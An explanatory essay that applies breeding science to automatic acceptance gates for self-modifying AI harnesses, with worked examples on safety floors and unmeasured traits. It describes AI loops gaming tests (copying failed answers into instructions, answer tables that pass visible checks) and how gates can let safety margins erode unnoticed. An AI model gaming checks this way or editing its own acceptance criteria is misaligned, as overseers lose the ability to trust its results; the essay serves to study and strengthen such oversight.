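# What breeding science predicts about accepting AI modifications through several hard thresholds

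## Acceptance gates and the breeder's problem of selecting on several traits

An acceptance gate is a rule for keeping or discarding a proposed change to an AI system. Engineers have long applied such rules by hand, but in some AI systems the model now writes the proposed changes and an automatic gate accepts or rejects them. The gate is often conjunctive, meaning that a change must pass every one of several tests, for example on performance and safety. Animal and plant breeders have long used the same kind of rule, which they call independent culling. They set a minimum for each trait and reject any candidate that fails to meet one of them. Quantitative genetics, the study of measurable differences that parents pass on to offspring, predicts how this rule affects both the traits breeders measure and those they don't.

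In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind that edits the harness, meaning the prompts, rules, tools and code around a fixed AI model. The model runs a set of tasks under its current harness, and the evaluation software groups the failures by cause. The same model then reads the grouped failures and writes several small edits to its own harness. One edit for the language model MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and improve it afterwards. Another made the harness instruct the model, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step.

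Each edited harness then runs on two sets of tasks, and the model has read about failures only from the first. It replaces the incumbent, the version currently in use, only if it passes at least as many tasks on each set and more on at least one. An edit that gains five tasks on the first set and loses one on the second is rejected, even though the total rises by four.

On 64 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench-2.0, the pass rate of MiniMax M2.5 rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Zhang and colleagues call their second task set "held-out" because the model is never shown how it failed there. But the gate uses that set in every round to decide which changes survive, so it is not held out in the strict sense. The main results do not rest on a strictly held-out set, so some of the measured gain may come from changes that passed the gate by luck.

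### What current gates require

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Huawei, puts two gates in series to stop shortcuts, which are changes that raise a test score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. For instance, an agent that edits its own harness can write the answers to failed questions into its instructions. The first gate inspects the text of every edited file. A separate AI judge scores from 0 to 1 how far the edit copies failed questions and their answers, and the gate rejects any edit that scores above 0.8. It also rejects any edit that inserts more than five new worked examples.

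An edit that passes the inspection goes on to a performance gate, which tests it on the current batch of 40 tasks and the two batches before that. Accuracy may drop by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one task in 40, on either earlier batch. On the current batch, Jiang and colleagues ask for an improvement but set the minimum gain to zero, so by their formula a tie also passes. An edit can therefore pass every accuracy threshold without improving accuracy on any batch.

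Other designs add different kinds of conditions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), recommends "layered gating", in which an agent's change to itself must pass checks on functional correctness, the limits of what its tools may do, and robustness to random disturbances before the agent commits it. They recommend this because self-modification makes accidents permanent. A malicious instruction that would have harmed only one session does lasting damage once the agent has written it into its memory or tool code.

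Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, states five conditions for accepting a self-proposed change:

- The change brings a strict, verified gain and has survived adversarial testing; a tie is not enough.
- The tests include fresh ones, so that the loop cannot overfit to an old suite.
- An external check of correctness decides, never the model's own confidence.
- The developers can undo the change in one step.
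- The part of the system that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.

Soni checked these conditions on all 72 possible inputs to a small formal model of the gate, and acknowledges that every result comes from the project's own test suite. The last condition has no equivalent on a farm, because animals can't adjust the scales used to weigh them.

Gates can be strict in practice. *Veritas*, a harness that generates programs for checking agents' work, went through 32 rounds of edits, some proposed by a model and some by the researchers. Each edit had to pass a mechanical check of its form and then an acceptance rule based on measured agreement. *Veritas* (2026) records four accepted rounds, two of them for only one benchmark. Not every loop uses a conjunctive gate. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists systems that keep the top scorer, and one that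 keeps any edit that improves the trade-off between tasks solved and compute used.

### Three ways to select on several traits

A trait is any property on which candidates differ, whether or not anyone measures it. Breeders nearly always care about more than one trait, and textbooks describe three basic methods of selecting on several. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) and *Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues) define these methods in much the same way.

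In tandem selection, a breeder improves one trait over several generations until it reaches the desired level, then turns to the next. An AI developer does something similar by tuning a model first for coding skill and then for refusing dangerous requests. The method does not protect the first trait while the second is under selection.

In independent culling, a breeder sets a minimum level for every trait at the same time. Any candidate that falls below the minimum on one trait is rejected, however good it is on the others.

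A selection index gives each candidate a single score, the weighted sum of its traits, and the breeder keeps the highest scorers. Strength in one trait can then make up for weakness in another. Suppose two traits each have a cut-off of 50. Culling keeps a candidate with scores of 51 and 51 and discards one with 49 and 95, but an index with equal weights ranks the second one higher. Hazel and Lush compared the gains from the three methods in 1942.

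Real AI loops mix these methods. HarnessEvolve culls during each pass through its training tasks, then ranks the survivors at the end of the pass on validation accuracy alone. In all of these loops, as in breeding but not in natural selection, a person sets the criteria. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes the related point that humans will, at least at first, decide which AI systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow.

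### The breeder's equation

A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because of her feed, and only the genes reach her calves. Heritability, written h², is the share of the measured variation that parents pass on. The selection differential, S, is the mean of the accepted candidates minus the mean of all candidates. The response, R, is the resulting change in the mean of the next generation. The breeder's equation connects the three:

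R = h²S

The plant-breeding textbook *Principles of Cultivar Development* (Fehr, 2024) credits this form to Lush in 1945. If a flock's fleeces average 4.0 kg and the breeder keeps sheep whose fleeces average 4.6 kg, S is 0.6 kg. With a heritability of 0.4, R is 0.24 kg, so the lambs will grow up to average 4.24 kg under the same conditions. The other 0.36 kg came from good pasture and luck, which the lambs don't inherit.

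Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the equation to AI loops that keep whatever scores better. They define heritability as s²/(s² + e²), where s² is the variance of the true effects of the proposed changes and e² is the variance of the measurement error. Heritability is thus the share of the variance in scores that reflects real and lasting differences, and it rises steeply as test items are added. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the error variance per test item is 0.1, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, heritability is about 0.13 with 16 test items and about 0.70 with 256.

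R is the gain over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent, so a positive R does not guarantee an improvement. Suppose the edits in a round lower the true pass rate by 2 points on average, and those that pass the gate show an average measured gain of 4 points. S is then 6 points. With a heritability of 0.3, the accepted edits are really 1.8 points better than the average edit but 0.2 points worse than the version they replace, even though every one of them could have shown a measured gain.

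### Two traits at once

Selection on one trait usually changes others. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a population in which tall individuals do not reproduce. Because height and weight are correlated, those that do reproduce are lighter than average as well as shorter, even though selection acted only on height. Whether their offspring are also lighter depends on the genetic covariance between the two traits, which measures how far their heritable parts vary together. A change in one trait caused by selection on another is called a correlated response.

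For several traits the breeder's equation becomes

R = G P⁻¹ S

R and S are now lists with one entry per trait. P is the matrix of measured variances and covariances, and G is the matrix of their genetic parts. Multiplying S by the inverse of P separates direct selection on each trait from selection due to its correlation with other traits. Multiplying the result by G gives R, the inherited change in each trait.

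In an invented herd, milk yield has a measured variance of 4, fertility has a measured variance of 6, and their measured covariance is 2. The measured covariance is positive because well-fed cows do better on both traits. The genetic covariance is −1, so genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other. The genetic variances are 1 for milk yield and 2 for fertility, which gives heritabilities of 1/4 and 1/3.

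Inverting P means swapping the two variances, changing the sign of the covariance, and dividing everything by 4 × 6 − 2 × 2 = 20. This gives 0.3 and 0.2 on the diagonal and −0.1 elsewhere. Suppose the breeder now culls on both traits, and the survivors' average is 2 units above the population's on each.

- Direct selection on milk: 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4
- Direct selection on fertility: −0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.2
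- Response in milk: 1 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- Response in fertility: −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0

The single-trait equation predicts gains of 0.5 in milk and 0.67 in fertility. Milk actually gains 0.2, and fertility does not change, although every surviving cow cleared the fertility threshold.

The fertility threshold did have an effect. If the breeder culls on milk alone, again with survivors 2 units above average for milk, their measured fertility is 1 unit above average, because the measured covariance is half the variance of milk.

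| | Threshold on milk only | Thresholds on both |
|---|---|---|
| Selection differential (milk, fertility) | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Direct selection (milk, fertility) | 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Response (milk, fertility) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.2, 0 |

With the milk threshold alone, fertility falls by half a unit in the next generation, even though the selected parents look more fertile than the herd. Adding the second threshold stops the fall but eliminates more than half the gain in milk. The same problem can occur in an AI loop whenever an easy draw of test tasks raises two scores together while the real effects of the edits improve one quality and worsen the other.

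A selection index combines the traits into one weighted score instead of setting a threshold for each. Beavis and colleagues derive the best weights as b = P⁻¹Ga, where a lists the value of a unit of each trait. If milk and fertility are equally valuable in the same herd, the weights are −0.1 for milk and 0.2 for fertility. Milk's weight is negative because measured milk yield in this herd has no covariance with a cow's total genetic worth but does indicate how much of her fertility figure comes from good feed. The index subtracts a little of the milk figure to correct for feed. Separate thresholds cannot make that correction, since each applies to only one figure. But the index needs good estimates of G, and none of the AI gates described above is based on one.

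### Matching the terms

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, similarly match terms from evolutionary biology to terms for AI systems. The match for breeding, given below, is limited because an edit is not an offspring and whoever proposes it may know what the gate tests.

| Breeding | AI development loop |
|---|---|
| Candidate animal or plant | Proposed change, applied to the incumbent |
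| Independent culling | Conjunctive gate |
| Selection index | One weighted score over several tests |
| Tandem selection | Tuning for one property, then for the next |
| Feed, weather, luck | Choice of test items, variation between runs |
| Heritability | Share of score differences that is real and lasting |
| Selection differential | Mean score of accepted changes minus mean score of all proposed changes |
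| Genetic covariance | How far the real effects of changes on two traits vary together |
| Correlated response | Real change in one trait caused by selection on another |

### Two rival expectations

People who build conjunctive gates expect them to block shortcuts, because a shortcut that passes one test should fail another, and each added threshold should leave fewer shortcuts available. Two results give this some direct support, though in both cases the designers had identified the shortcut beforehand and built a check for it. When Jiang and colleagues removed the check for copied answers and excess examples, accuracy on one of their telecom benchmarks ended at 80.1% instead of 86.9%. In a trial run by Soni, the gate rejected a candidate that had only inflated the model's confidence, while the accuracy of the small model under test rose from 20% to 70%.

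The competing prediction is that gates shift selection pressure elsewhere, because search keeps anything that passes, whether or not it does what the designers intended. Shah and Kathrotia describe searches that produced programs with built-in tables of answers. These programs passed every visible check but failed completely on hidden inputs. Lo and Zhao prove, within their mathematical model of adaptation, that when the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only speeds convergence on that target.

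In breeding terms, the danger is an unmeasured trait, one that matters but enters no threshold or score. A plausible example is a system's margin, the number of further safeguards that can fail before harm appears. A test that checks only for harm gives the same pass to a system with three working safeguards as to a system with one. If changes that raise the tested scores tend to reduce the margin, selecting on those scores will reduce it too, as a correlated response, and the gate will not detect the loss. If those changes tend to increase the margin, selection will increase it even though the gate does not measure it. If the real effects on the scores and the margin are unrelated, selecting on the scores neither protects nor reduces the margin.

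## Theory and simulation: what thresholds do to the traits they measure

Hazel and Lush compared how much the three methods improve the traits they test in the simplest case, where the traits are unrelated and all equally variable, heritable and valuable. An index gave the largest gain, independent culling came second and tandem selection last. Young later dropped most of these simplifications and found that an index never does worse than culling, though it sometimes does no better.

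### How far culling falls behind an index

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a breeder keeps the top-scoring share p of candidates. In standard deviations (SD), the selection differential is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, divided by p. It is 0.80 SD when the breeder keeps the top half and 2.06 SD when the breeder keeps the top 5%.

Suppose a breeder selects on n equal, unrelated traits and keeps a share p of the candidates. An index adds up the trait scores, and the SD of the total is √n times the SD of one trait. If i is the selection differential for the share p, in SDs, the chosen candidates beat the average total by i√n trait SDs, and each trait contributes i/√n. A breeder who culls on each trait separately must keep a share p^(1/n) at each threshold, which is much larger than p, to end up with the same share overall. With two traits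 and 5% kept overall, 22.4% of candidates pass each threshold, and the differential on each trait is 1.34 SD, against 1.46 SD for the index.

The index therefore gains 1.09 times as much as culling, the ratio Young gives for this case. With 80% kept, Young's ratio is 1.19. The index's advantage shrinks under harsher selection because very high scores on either trait are rare, so most candidates with an exceptional total are good on both traits and also pass separate thresholds.

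The gap is wider when the traits' measured scores are negatively correlated. If both thresholds sit at the average, a quarter of candidates clear both when the scores are uncorrelated, but only a sixth do at a correlation of −0.5. To keep as many candidates as before, the breeder has to lower the thresholds. At that correlation, Young's ratio is 1.43 with half the candidates kept and 1.22 with a tenth kept. At a correlation of +0.5, the ratios are only 1.05 and 1.03. These figures are for two equally important traits with the same heritability and variance. In that case, the genetic correlation doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales the gains from both methods by the same factor.

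When one trait matters much more than the other, culling does about as well as the index, but only by nearly ignoring the lesser trait. Young defines a trait's importance as the product of its value per unit, its heritability and its measured SD. For a breeder who keeps 20% of candidates overall, the best thresholds on two equally important traits pass 45% each. If the first trait is twice as important, the best thresholds pass 24% on the first and 82% on the second. At four to one, it is best to set no threshold on the second trait.

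Because heritability is part of that product, a noisy test is treated as an unimportant one. If the designer set thresholds only to maximize the expected gain, a safety test with few items could end up with a threshold that most candidates pass, even if it measured something very valuable.

### Each added gate weakens the others

The same formulas show what happens when a designer adds tests but keeps the overall acceptance rate fixed. The table assumes that the traits are equal and unrelated, and that the designer accepts 5% of candidates.

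| Number of traits | Share passing each gate | Differential per trait, culling (SD) | Differential per trait, index (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 54.9% | 0.72 | 0.92 |

With five thresholds, selection on each trait is about a third as strong as with one. Each threshold is now slightly below the average candidate's score, so a proposal that is mediocre on all five tests can be among the 5% that pass. Adding traits also weakens selection on each trait under the index, but less, so the index's advantage over culling grows to 28% with five traits.

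Although each trait's differential shrinks as gates are added under culling, the sum over all traits rises from 2.06 SD with one gate to 3.60 SD with five, so a designer who cares equally about five properties gets more improvement in total. But the first gate stays as strong as before only if the loop also generates many more candidates. Keeping the differential at 2.06 SD on every trait requires accepting only candidates in the top 5% on each. One candidate in 400 meets that standard for two unrelated traits, one in 8,000 for three, and one in 3.2 million for five.

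The best thresholds usually aren't equally strict. Ducrocq and Colleau (1989), in *Optimum truncation points for independent culling level selection*, developed an algorithm that finds the most profitable thresholds for any number of traits and ran it for up to six. In one example, the six traits were worth nearly the same and no two had a correlation stronger than 0.3. With 2.5% of candidates kept, the best thresholds still ranged from 0.88 SD below the average on one trait to 0.97 SD above it on another. With stronger correlations or more unequal values, the best plan may set no threshold for some traits.

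A threshold that almost every candidate passes has little effect on the average. Suppose 95% of candidates clear a safety threshold. The 5% that fail average 2.06 SD below the mean, but removing them raises the average of the rest by only 0.11 SD (2.06 × 5/95). Keeping only the top 5% on the same score would raise the average by 2.06 SD, 19 times as much. With a heritability of 0.5, the 95% threshold raises the next round's average by about 0.05 SD.

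Such a gate does very little to raise the trait, but it may still be worth having because the few candidates it rejects could be disastrous. The overall acceptance rate does not show which gates are this weak. A loop that accepts one edit in eight, as Veritas did, might make nearly all its rejections on a single test while its other tests reject almost nothing.

### How a surplus above the floor disappears

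Candidates pass a threshold whether they exceed it by 3 SD or only barely. If a gain on another trait reduces that margin, the threshold does not prevent the trade-off until candidates start to fail.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. An AI loop scores every candidate on performance and on safety. Both scores have a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.5, and the measured scores are uncorrelated. The genetic covariance is −0.2, so changes that really improve performance tend to reduce safety a little. Each round, the loop keeps candidates that are in the top 20% on performance and clear a fixed safety floor. The average real quality of the kept candidates becomes the average for the next round. The average safety score starts 2 SD above the floor. The example assumes that scores stay normally distributed and their variances and covariances stay constant.

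In the first round, the top 20% on performance average 1.40 SD above the mean. Because the genetic covariance between performance and safety is −0.2, selecting them lowers safety by 0.2 × 1.40 = 0.28 SD. The safety floor raises safety by only 0.5 × 0.055 = 0.03 SD, because 97.7% of candidates clear it and the selection differential on safety is therefore just 0.055 SD. Overall, safety falls by 0.25 SD while performance rises by 0.69 SD.

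| Round | Average safety score above the floor (SD) | Share of candidates clearing the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 98% |
| After 1 | 1.75 | 96% |
| After 5 | 0.96 | 83% |
| After 10 | 0.54 | 70% |
| Long run | 0.40 | 66% |

As the average falls, more candidates fail the safety test, so selection for safety gets stronger. The decline stops when the average is about 0.4 SD above the floor. At that point the test rejects a third of all candidates, which raises the average by 0.28 SD and exactly offsets the decline. By then the average has lost four-fifths of its original surplus, even though every accepted version passed the test.

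Some of those passes are also due to luck, because half the variance in safety scores is measurement error. At the start, fewer than one in a hundred accepted candidates has a real safety level below the floor, but about a quarter do once the average has settled near the floor. A surplus above the floor protects against measurement error as well as later changes, and by this stage the loop has used it up.

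As in the invented dairy herd, shared luck hides the trade-off, so an engineer who plotted the two measured scores against each other in the first round would see no pattern.

The result depends heavily on the sign of the covariance. Under the same gate, safety would rise by only about 0.03 SD in the first round if the covariance were zero, but by about 0.31 SD if it were +0.2.

These results also depend on the performance bar rising with the candidates while the safety floor stays fixed. If the loop instead reset the safety floor each round to match the average candidate, half the candidates would fail on safety, the selection differential would be 0.80 SD, and safety would rise by 0.12 SD a round (0.40 − 0.28). Performance would still improve, but by 0.54 SD instead of 0.69. The Self-Harness gate works somewhat like this, since it compares each edit with the incumbent's own score. An equal-weight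 index that keeps the top 20% raises both traits by 0.30 SD a round, a larger gain in safety than the moving floor produces but a smaller gain in performance.

Breeders know how to stop this kind of loss. Young and Weiler (1960), in *Selection for two correlated traits by independent culling levels*, derived the effects of two thresholds on two correlated traits and drew charts for finding the best pair. Young uses their equations to show that a breeder can choose thresholds so that one trait improves while the other stays constant. In the example above, that means placing the safety floor 0.4 SD below the average from the first round and moving it if the average moves. To set these thresholds, the breeder needs an estimate of the genetic covariance between the traits.

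Selection on an index can also make a trait worse. In Young's example of Merino sheep, an index built from published estimates for fleece weight and crimp (the waviness of the wool) would be expected to reduce crimp over the generations. The index maximizes total value, so selecting on it reduces a less valuable trait whenever the gain in a more valuable one outweighs the loss.

Hybrid wheat shows both methods doing this. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement*, calculated the expected yearly change in grain yield and protein content, which have a genetic correlation of −0.40 and of which yield is worth far more. In the faster of the two breeding schemes they compared, which predicts the value of new lines from their DNA before any field trial, the results were:

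| Method | Yearly gain in overall merit | Yearly change in protein (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent culling | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Selection index | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| Restricted index | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Culling lowers protein even though the method allows for a protein threshold. Marulanda and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the most overall merit, and those protect protein only as far as its price justifies. The restricted index keeps protein constant by design and still achieves more overall merit than culling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to culling, because the researchers split the budget between field plots and DNA tests in the way that worked best for the index.

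### What a gate buys

The case for a gate is that some failures can't be made up for by strengths elsewhere. Suppose a developer ranks candidates by the sum of two equal, unrelated scores and keeps the top 20%. If the scores are normally distributed, exactly 20% of the chosen candidates will be below average on one trait but strong enough on the other to be selected. If the developer keeps only the top 5%, that share falls to 5%. A conjunctive gate that requires at least an average score on both traits would reject every candidate whose measured score is below average on either one.

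Young's ranking does not show whether that protection is worth the lost gain, because it treats merit as a weighted sum, in which one more unit of a trait always adds the same value. Young warns that the methods may compare quite differently when the relationships involved are not linear. Merit is not a weighted sum if a candidate below the safety floor is worthless however well it performs.

Ducrocq and Colleau make a similar point about cattle. Breeders sometimes insist on rejecting animals that are extreme on some trait, which implies that the trait's value is non-linear. Ducrocq and Colleau add that the lost gain may be hard to justify if the non-linearity is slight or doubtful. By that standard, a hard floor suits properties such as refusing to help build a weapon better than properties such as politeness, where a small shortfall does little harm.

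A developer can also combine the methods by rejecting every candidate below the safety floor and then ranking the rest on an index that still gives credit for safety above the floor. HarnessEvolve's final ranking uses only accuracy, so candidates get no credit for exceeding the thresholds on other traits.

Gates also save money. An index needs every measurement on every candidate, whereas breeders who cull can run the cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for the candidates that remain. Plant breeders can't test the bread quality of thousands of seedlings, and some traits appear only in older plants. Ducrocq and Colleau give this as the second main reason breeders cull. AI developers face a similar constraint, since scanning an edited file takes far less computing than a full run of agent tasks, so it makes sense for HarnessEvolve to scan first.

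According to *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding* (Batista, Gaynor and colleagues, 2021), breeders often overlook that the best thresholds depend on the same trait values as the best index and are harder to calculate. Thresholds look simpler because nobody has to state how much one trait is worth in terms of another. A designer who sets them by feel still gives each trait a relative value, without knowing what it is.

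### Twenty cycles of simulated selection

Young's ratios describe one round of selection, but selection changes the population it acts on. Batista and colleagues simulated a crop-breeding programme over 20 cycles to see whether the difference between the methods would last. In each cycle 50 parents produced 5,000 offspring, and the programme chose the next 50 parents either by an index or by culling on one trait and then on the other. The two traits had a genetic correlation of −0.5 and depended on 10,000 positions in the genome. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

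The simulations varied accuracy, the correlation between a plant's true genetic value and the programme's estimate of it. When the programme recalculated the best thresholds in every cycle, culling gave about the same gains as the index at accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.99, the index finished only 4% ahead.

Two features of the design helped culling. The thresholds moved to their best positions in every cycle, and they applied to estimated genetic values, each of which already combined the measurements of both traits. The near-tie therefore shows how well culling can do with these advantages, neither of which the AI gates described earlier have.

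Batista and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that kept the best 10% on the first trait and then the best 10% of those on the second. They measured each method's efficiency by how much gain it produced for a given loss of genetic diversity. When the two traits were equally valuable, the index was 10% more efficient than this rule. Its advantage grew to 128% when the second trait was worth 2.5 times as much as the first, and to 310% when the second was worth five times as much.

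When the two traits were equally valuable, the programme did best by keeping 29% of plants on the first trait and then about 3% of those on the second, rather than 10% at each step. When the second trait was worth 2.5 times as much as the first, the best share to keep on the first rose to 93%, and at five times as much it rose to 99%. Batista and colleagues found little or no evidence that plant breeders calculate their thresholds. Most breeders probably rely on intuition, and their crops have improved anyway.

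### The Bulmer effect

Both methods worsened the conflict between the traits. At an accuracy of 0.99, the genetic correlation after 20 cycles was 29% more unfavourable under culling and 64% more unfavourable under the index. A correlation that began at −0.50 would reach about −0.65 under culling and −0.82 under the index. At an accuracy of 0.3, the correlation became 9% more unfavourable under culling and 17% more under the index.

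Batista and colleagues attribute the faster change under the index to the Bulmer effect, which M. G. Bulmer described in 1971. Selection on a total creates a negative association between its parts. For example, if you roll two dice many times and keep only the rolls that add up to 9 or more, any kept roll with a 3 on the first die must have a 6 on the second. When the first die shows 4, the second averages 5.5, and when the first shows 6, the second averages 4.5. The dice don't influence each other, but among the kept rolls a high number on one goes with a lower number on the other.

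Parents chosen by an index resemble the kept rolls. Some were chosen because they had a very high first trait and a middling second one, and others because they had the reverse. Their offspring inherit genes in those combinations, so the negative association between the traits carries over into the next generation and makes it harder to improve both together.

Culling on the dice means keeping only the rolls in which each die shows at least 4. The second die then averages 5 whatever the first one shows, so culling creates no new trade-off, but it narrows the range of each die from 1 to 6 down to 4 to 6. Culling also narrowed the traits in the simulation. At an accuracy of 0.99, it reduced the genetic SD of the two traits by 68% and 55%, while the index reduced it by only 3% and 4%. The index keeps specialists in either trait, so the plants it selects vary more.

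This helps explain the near-tie in total gain. An index makes better use of the variation in any one cycle, but it worsens the correlation that selection must overcome in the next.

The mathematics and the simulation give the same direction of change. *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* (Itoh, 1991) proves that when two traits have equal weights and equal heritabilities, one round of index selection always moves their genetic correlation towards −1. *Genetic variance and correlation after selection for two traits* (Bennett and Swiger, 1980) compared culling, index selection and a third method that favours extreme individuals. When selection raised both traits, culling tended to leave the least unfavourable correlation.

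The Bulmer effect itself is temporary, because it comes from the way selection groups genes together, and reproduction shuffles them again. Itoh calculates that one generation without selection undoes half the change. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, finds that the related change in genetic variance reverses quickly once selection stops.

Selection can also worsen the correlation permanently by changing which gene variants remain. A variant that improves both traits spreads until every plant carries it, and then no longer contributes to the differences between plants. Variants that improve one trait but worsen the other spread more slowly or not at all, so they make up a growing share of the remaining variation. Pausing selection does not restore the lost variation.

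## Theory: what happens to traits no threshold measures

Selecting candidates with a threshold can change traits that the threshold does not measure. The candidates that pass may differ from the rest in many other ways, and some of those differences carry over to the next version. A short formula gives the size of the shift in any trait, measured or not.

### The covariance with passing

Give every candidate a 1 if it passes the gate and a 0 if it fails. For any trait,

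mean of candidates that pass − mean of all candidates = covariance of the trait with passing ÷ pass rate

The covariance is the average of each candidate's trait value times its pass mark (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), minus the product of the two separate averages. In a hypothetical review of ten edits, four pass and six fail. The trait is the system's margin after each edit, which the gate does not test. The four edits that pass have margins of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Five of the six that fail have a margin of 3, and the other has a margin of 2.

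The average margin over all ten is 2.5. Multiplying each margin by its pass mark and averaging gives 8/10 = 0.8, and subtracting 0.4 × 2.5 leaves a covariance of −0.2. Dividing by the pass rate of 0.4 gives a shift of −0.5. The edits that passed do average 2.0 instead of 2.5.

Biologists call this the Robertson–Price identity, after Alan Robertson and George Price. Morrissey (2020), in *Analysis of univariate phenotypic selection*, gives a proof that covers the case where each animal either survives or dies. Each animal scores 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. Dividing that score by the survival rate gives the animal's relative fitness, which averages 1 over the population. The survivors' mean trait value equals the population average of trait times relative fitness. Subtracting the population's mean before selection leaves the covariance between the trait and relative fitness.

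The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any distribution of traits and any number of thresholds. Even with five thresholds, each candidate still either passes or fails the gate as a whole. The identity also implies that if a share p of candidates passes, no trait, tested or untested, can shift by more than √((1 − p)/p) SD in one round. The limit is 0.23 SD when 95% pass, 2 SD when 20% pass and 4.4 SD when 5% pass.

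A developer can estimate the shift without knowing why it happens. It equals the share of candidates that fail, multiplied by the difference between the averages of those that pass and those that fail. In the review of ten edits, that is 0.6 × (2.00 − 2.83) = −0.5. Auditing a random sample of edits is therefore enough, as long as it includes rejected edits as well as accepted ones. Margin still counts as an unmeasured trait if the audit results aren't used to decide which edits to accept.

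### What the next version inherits

The identity describes the candidates at the moment of selection, before they pass anything on. The Price equation adds a second term for whatever changes afterwards. For example, a calf does not inherit the effect of good pasture on its mother. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) derives both forms of the breeder's equation from the Price equation by applying the identity to the inherited part of a trait alone, which makes the second term small enough to ignore in most cases.

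Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. Body mass is partly heritable, so the single-trait breeder's equation predicts that later generations will be heavier.

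Hajduk and colleagues found that survivors were heavier than average but did not carry detectably more genes for high mass. They found no evidence of a genetic covariance between mass and survival. Mass and survival rose and fell together both within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both. The estimate of genetic covariance is uncertain enough to allow a small effect in either direction.

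To avoid the same error, a developer should audit AI edits in a separate run from the acceptance test, so that one easy run can't raise both results.

To predict the inherited change in an unmeasured trait U, start with the identity. The shift in the inherited part of U is its covariance with passing, divided by the pass rate. The gate uses only the measured scores, so U can be related to passing only through those scores. If the expected value of U changes in a straight line with each score, a standard regression gives the slopes. They are c P⁻¹, where c lists the covariances between the inherited part of U and each score, and P is the matrix of measured variances and covariances. Averaging over the candidates that pass gives

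change in U = c P⁻¹ S

This is one row of G P⁻¹ S. The trait U needs a row in G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, but not in P or S, because the gate never uses it. If the luck in the test scores is unrelated to the inherited part of U, the entries of c are genetic covariances.

LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equation for two traits as a sum of direct and indirect effects. For an unmeasured trait, the direct effect is zero, so only the indirect effects remain.

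Robertson worked out the covariance result while studying why farmers remove cows from dairy herds. *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (Robertson, 1966) points out that little was known about the reasons for culling. Farmers might keep a cow partly for her yield and partly for her health or temper. Multiplying the selection differential for yield by its heritability could then give the wrong estimate of genetic gain. Robertson's alternative was to compare groups of daughters from different bulls and calculate the covariance between the groups' survival and their average yield.

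An automatic AI gate has an advantage here because its designers know which scores it uses. They lose that advantage if staff also use their judgement to choose among the edits that pass, because nobody has recorded what those choices depend on.

### Where genetic covariances come from

One gene can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In fruit flies, for example, differences in how a gene called *tan* is regulated affect two pigmentation traits, according to *Pleiotropic effects of regulatory variation in tan*. Selecting flies on one of these traits will also change the other when the variation being selected comes from *tan*.

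Linkage is a second source of genetic correlation. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, even if each affects only one trait. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the genetic correlation between two traits, each controlled by a single gene, in the offspring of a cross as 1 − 2r, where r is the share of offspring in which the two genes have separated. The correlation is 0.8 when the genes have separated in a tenth of offspring and zero when they have separated in half, as happens with genes on different chromosomes. If the genes act in opposite directions, the correlation has the opposite sign. A single gene that affects both traits gives a correlation of 1 or −1.

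Breeders can wait for linked genes to separate. In a randomly mating population, each generation removes a fraction r of the remaining association between two genes, where r is the recombination rate between them. With r = 0.1, about a third of the association remains after ten generations. Recombination does not weaken a correlation caused by pleiotropy in this way, because the same gene affects both traits.

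Both causes have counterparts among edits to an AI system. One proposal might contain a better search instruction and an unrelated line that switches off a log. The gate must accept or reject the two together, so accepting the better search also means losing the log. Testing the two lines as separate proposals removes the link. But a single instruction to finish quickly may both save time and reduce checking, and a developer can't separate those effects by splitting the proposal.

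Limited resources can also make traits conflict. Resource allocation theory, which Beilharz and colleagues developed, starts from the fact that an animal can't use the same energy twice. Natural selection raises fitness until animals use what their environment offers as efficiently as they can, which usually means moderate levels of growth, reproduction and defence. Rauw (2012) explains in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* that when breeders then select for a demanding trait, the selected animals may direct resources to that trait first and have less left for other demands.

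Fighting infection is one such demand. Rauw reports that each degree of fever requires 7–15% more energy, depending on the species. In one experiment, house sparrows raised their resting metabolic rate by 29% after an injection that triggered an immune response. A breeder who measures only growth would not notice that the animals had become less able to meet this demand until they fell ill. Economists have described a similar problem in workers who shift effort from untested tasks to tested ones.

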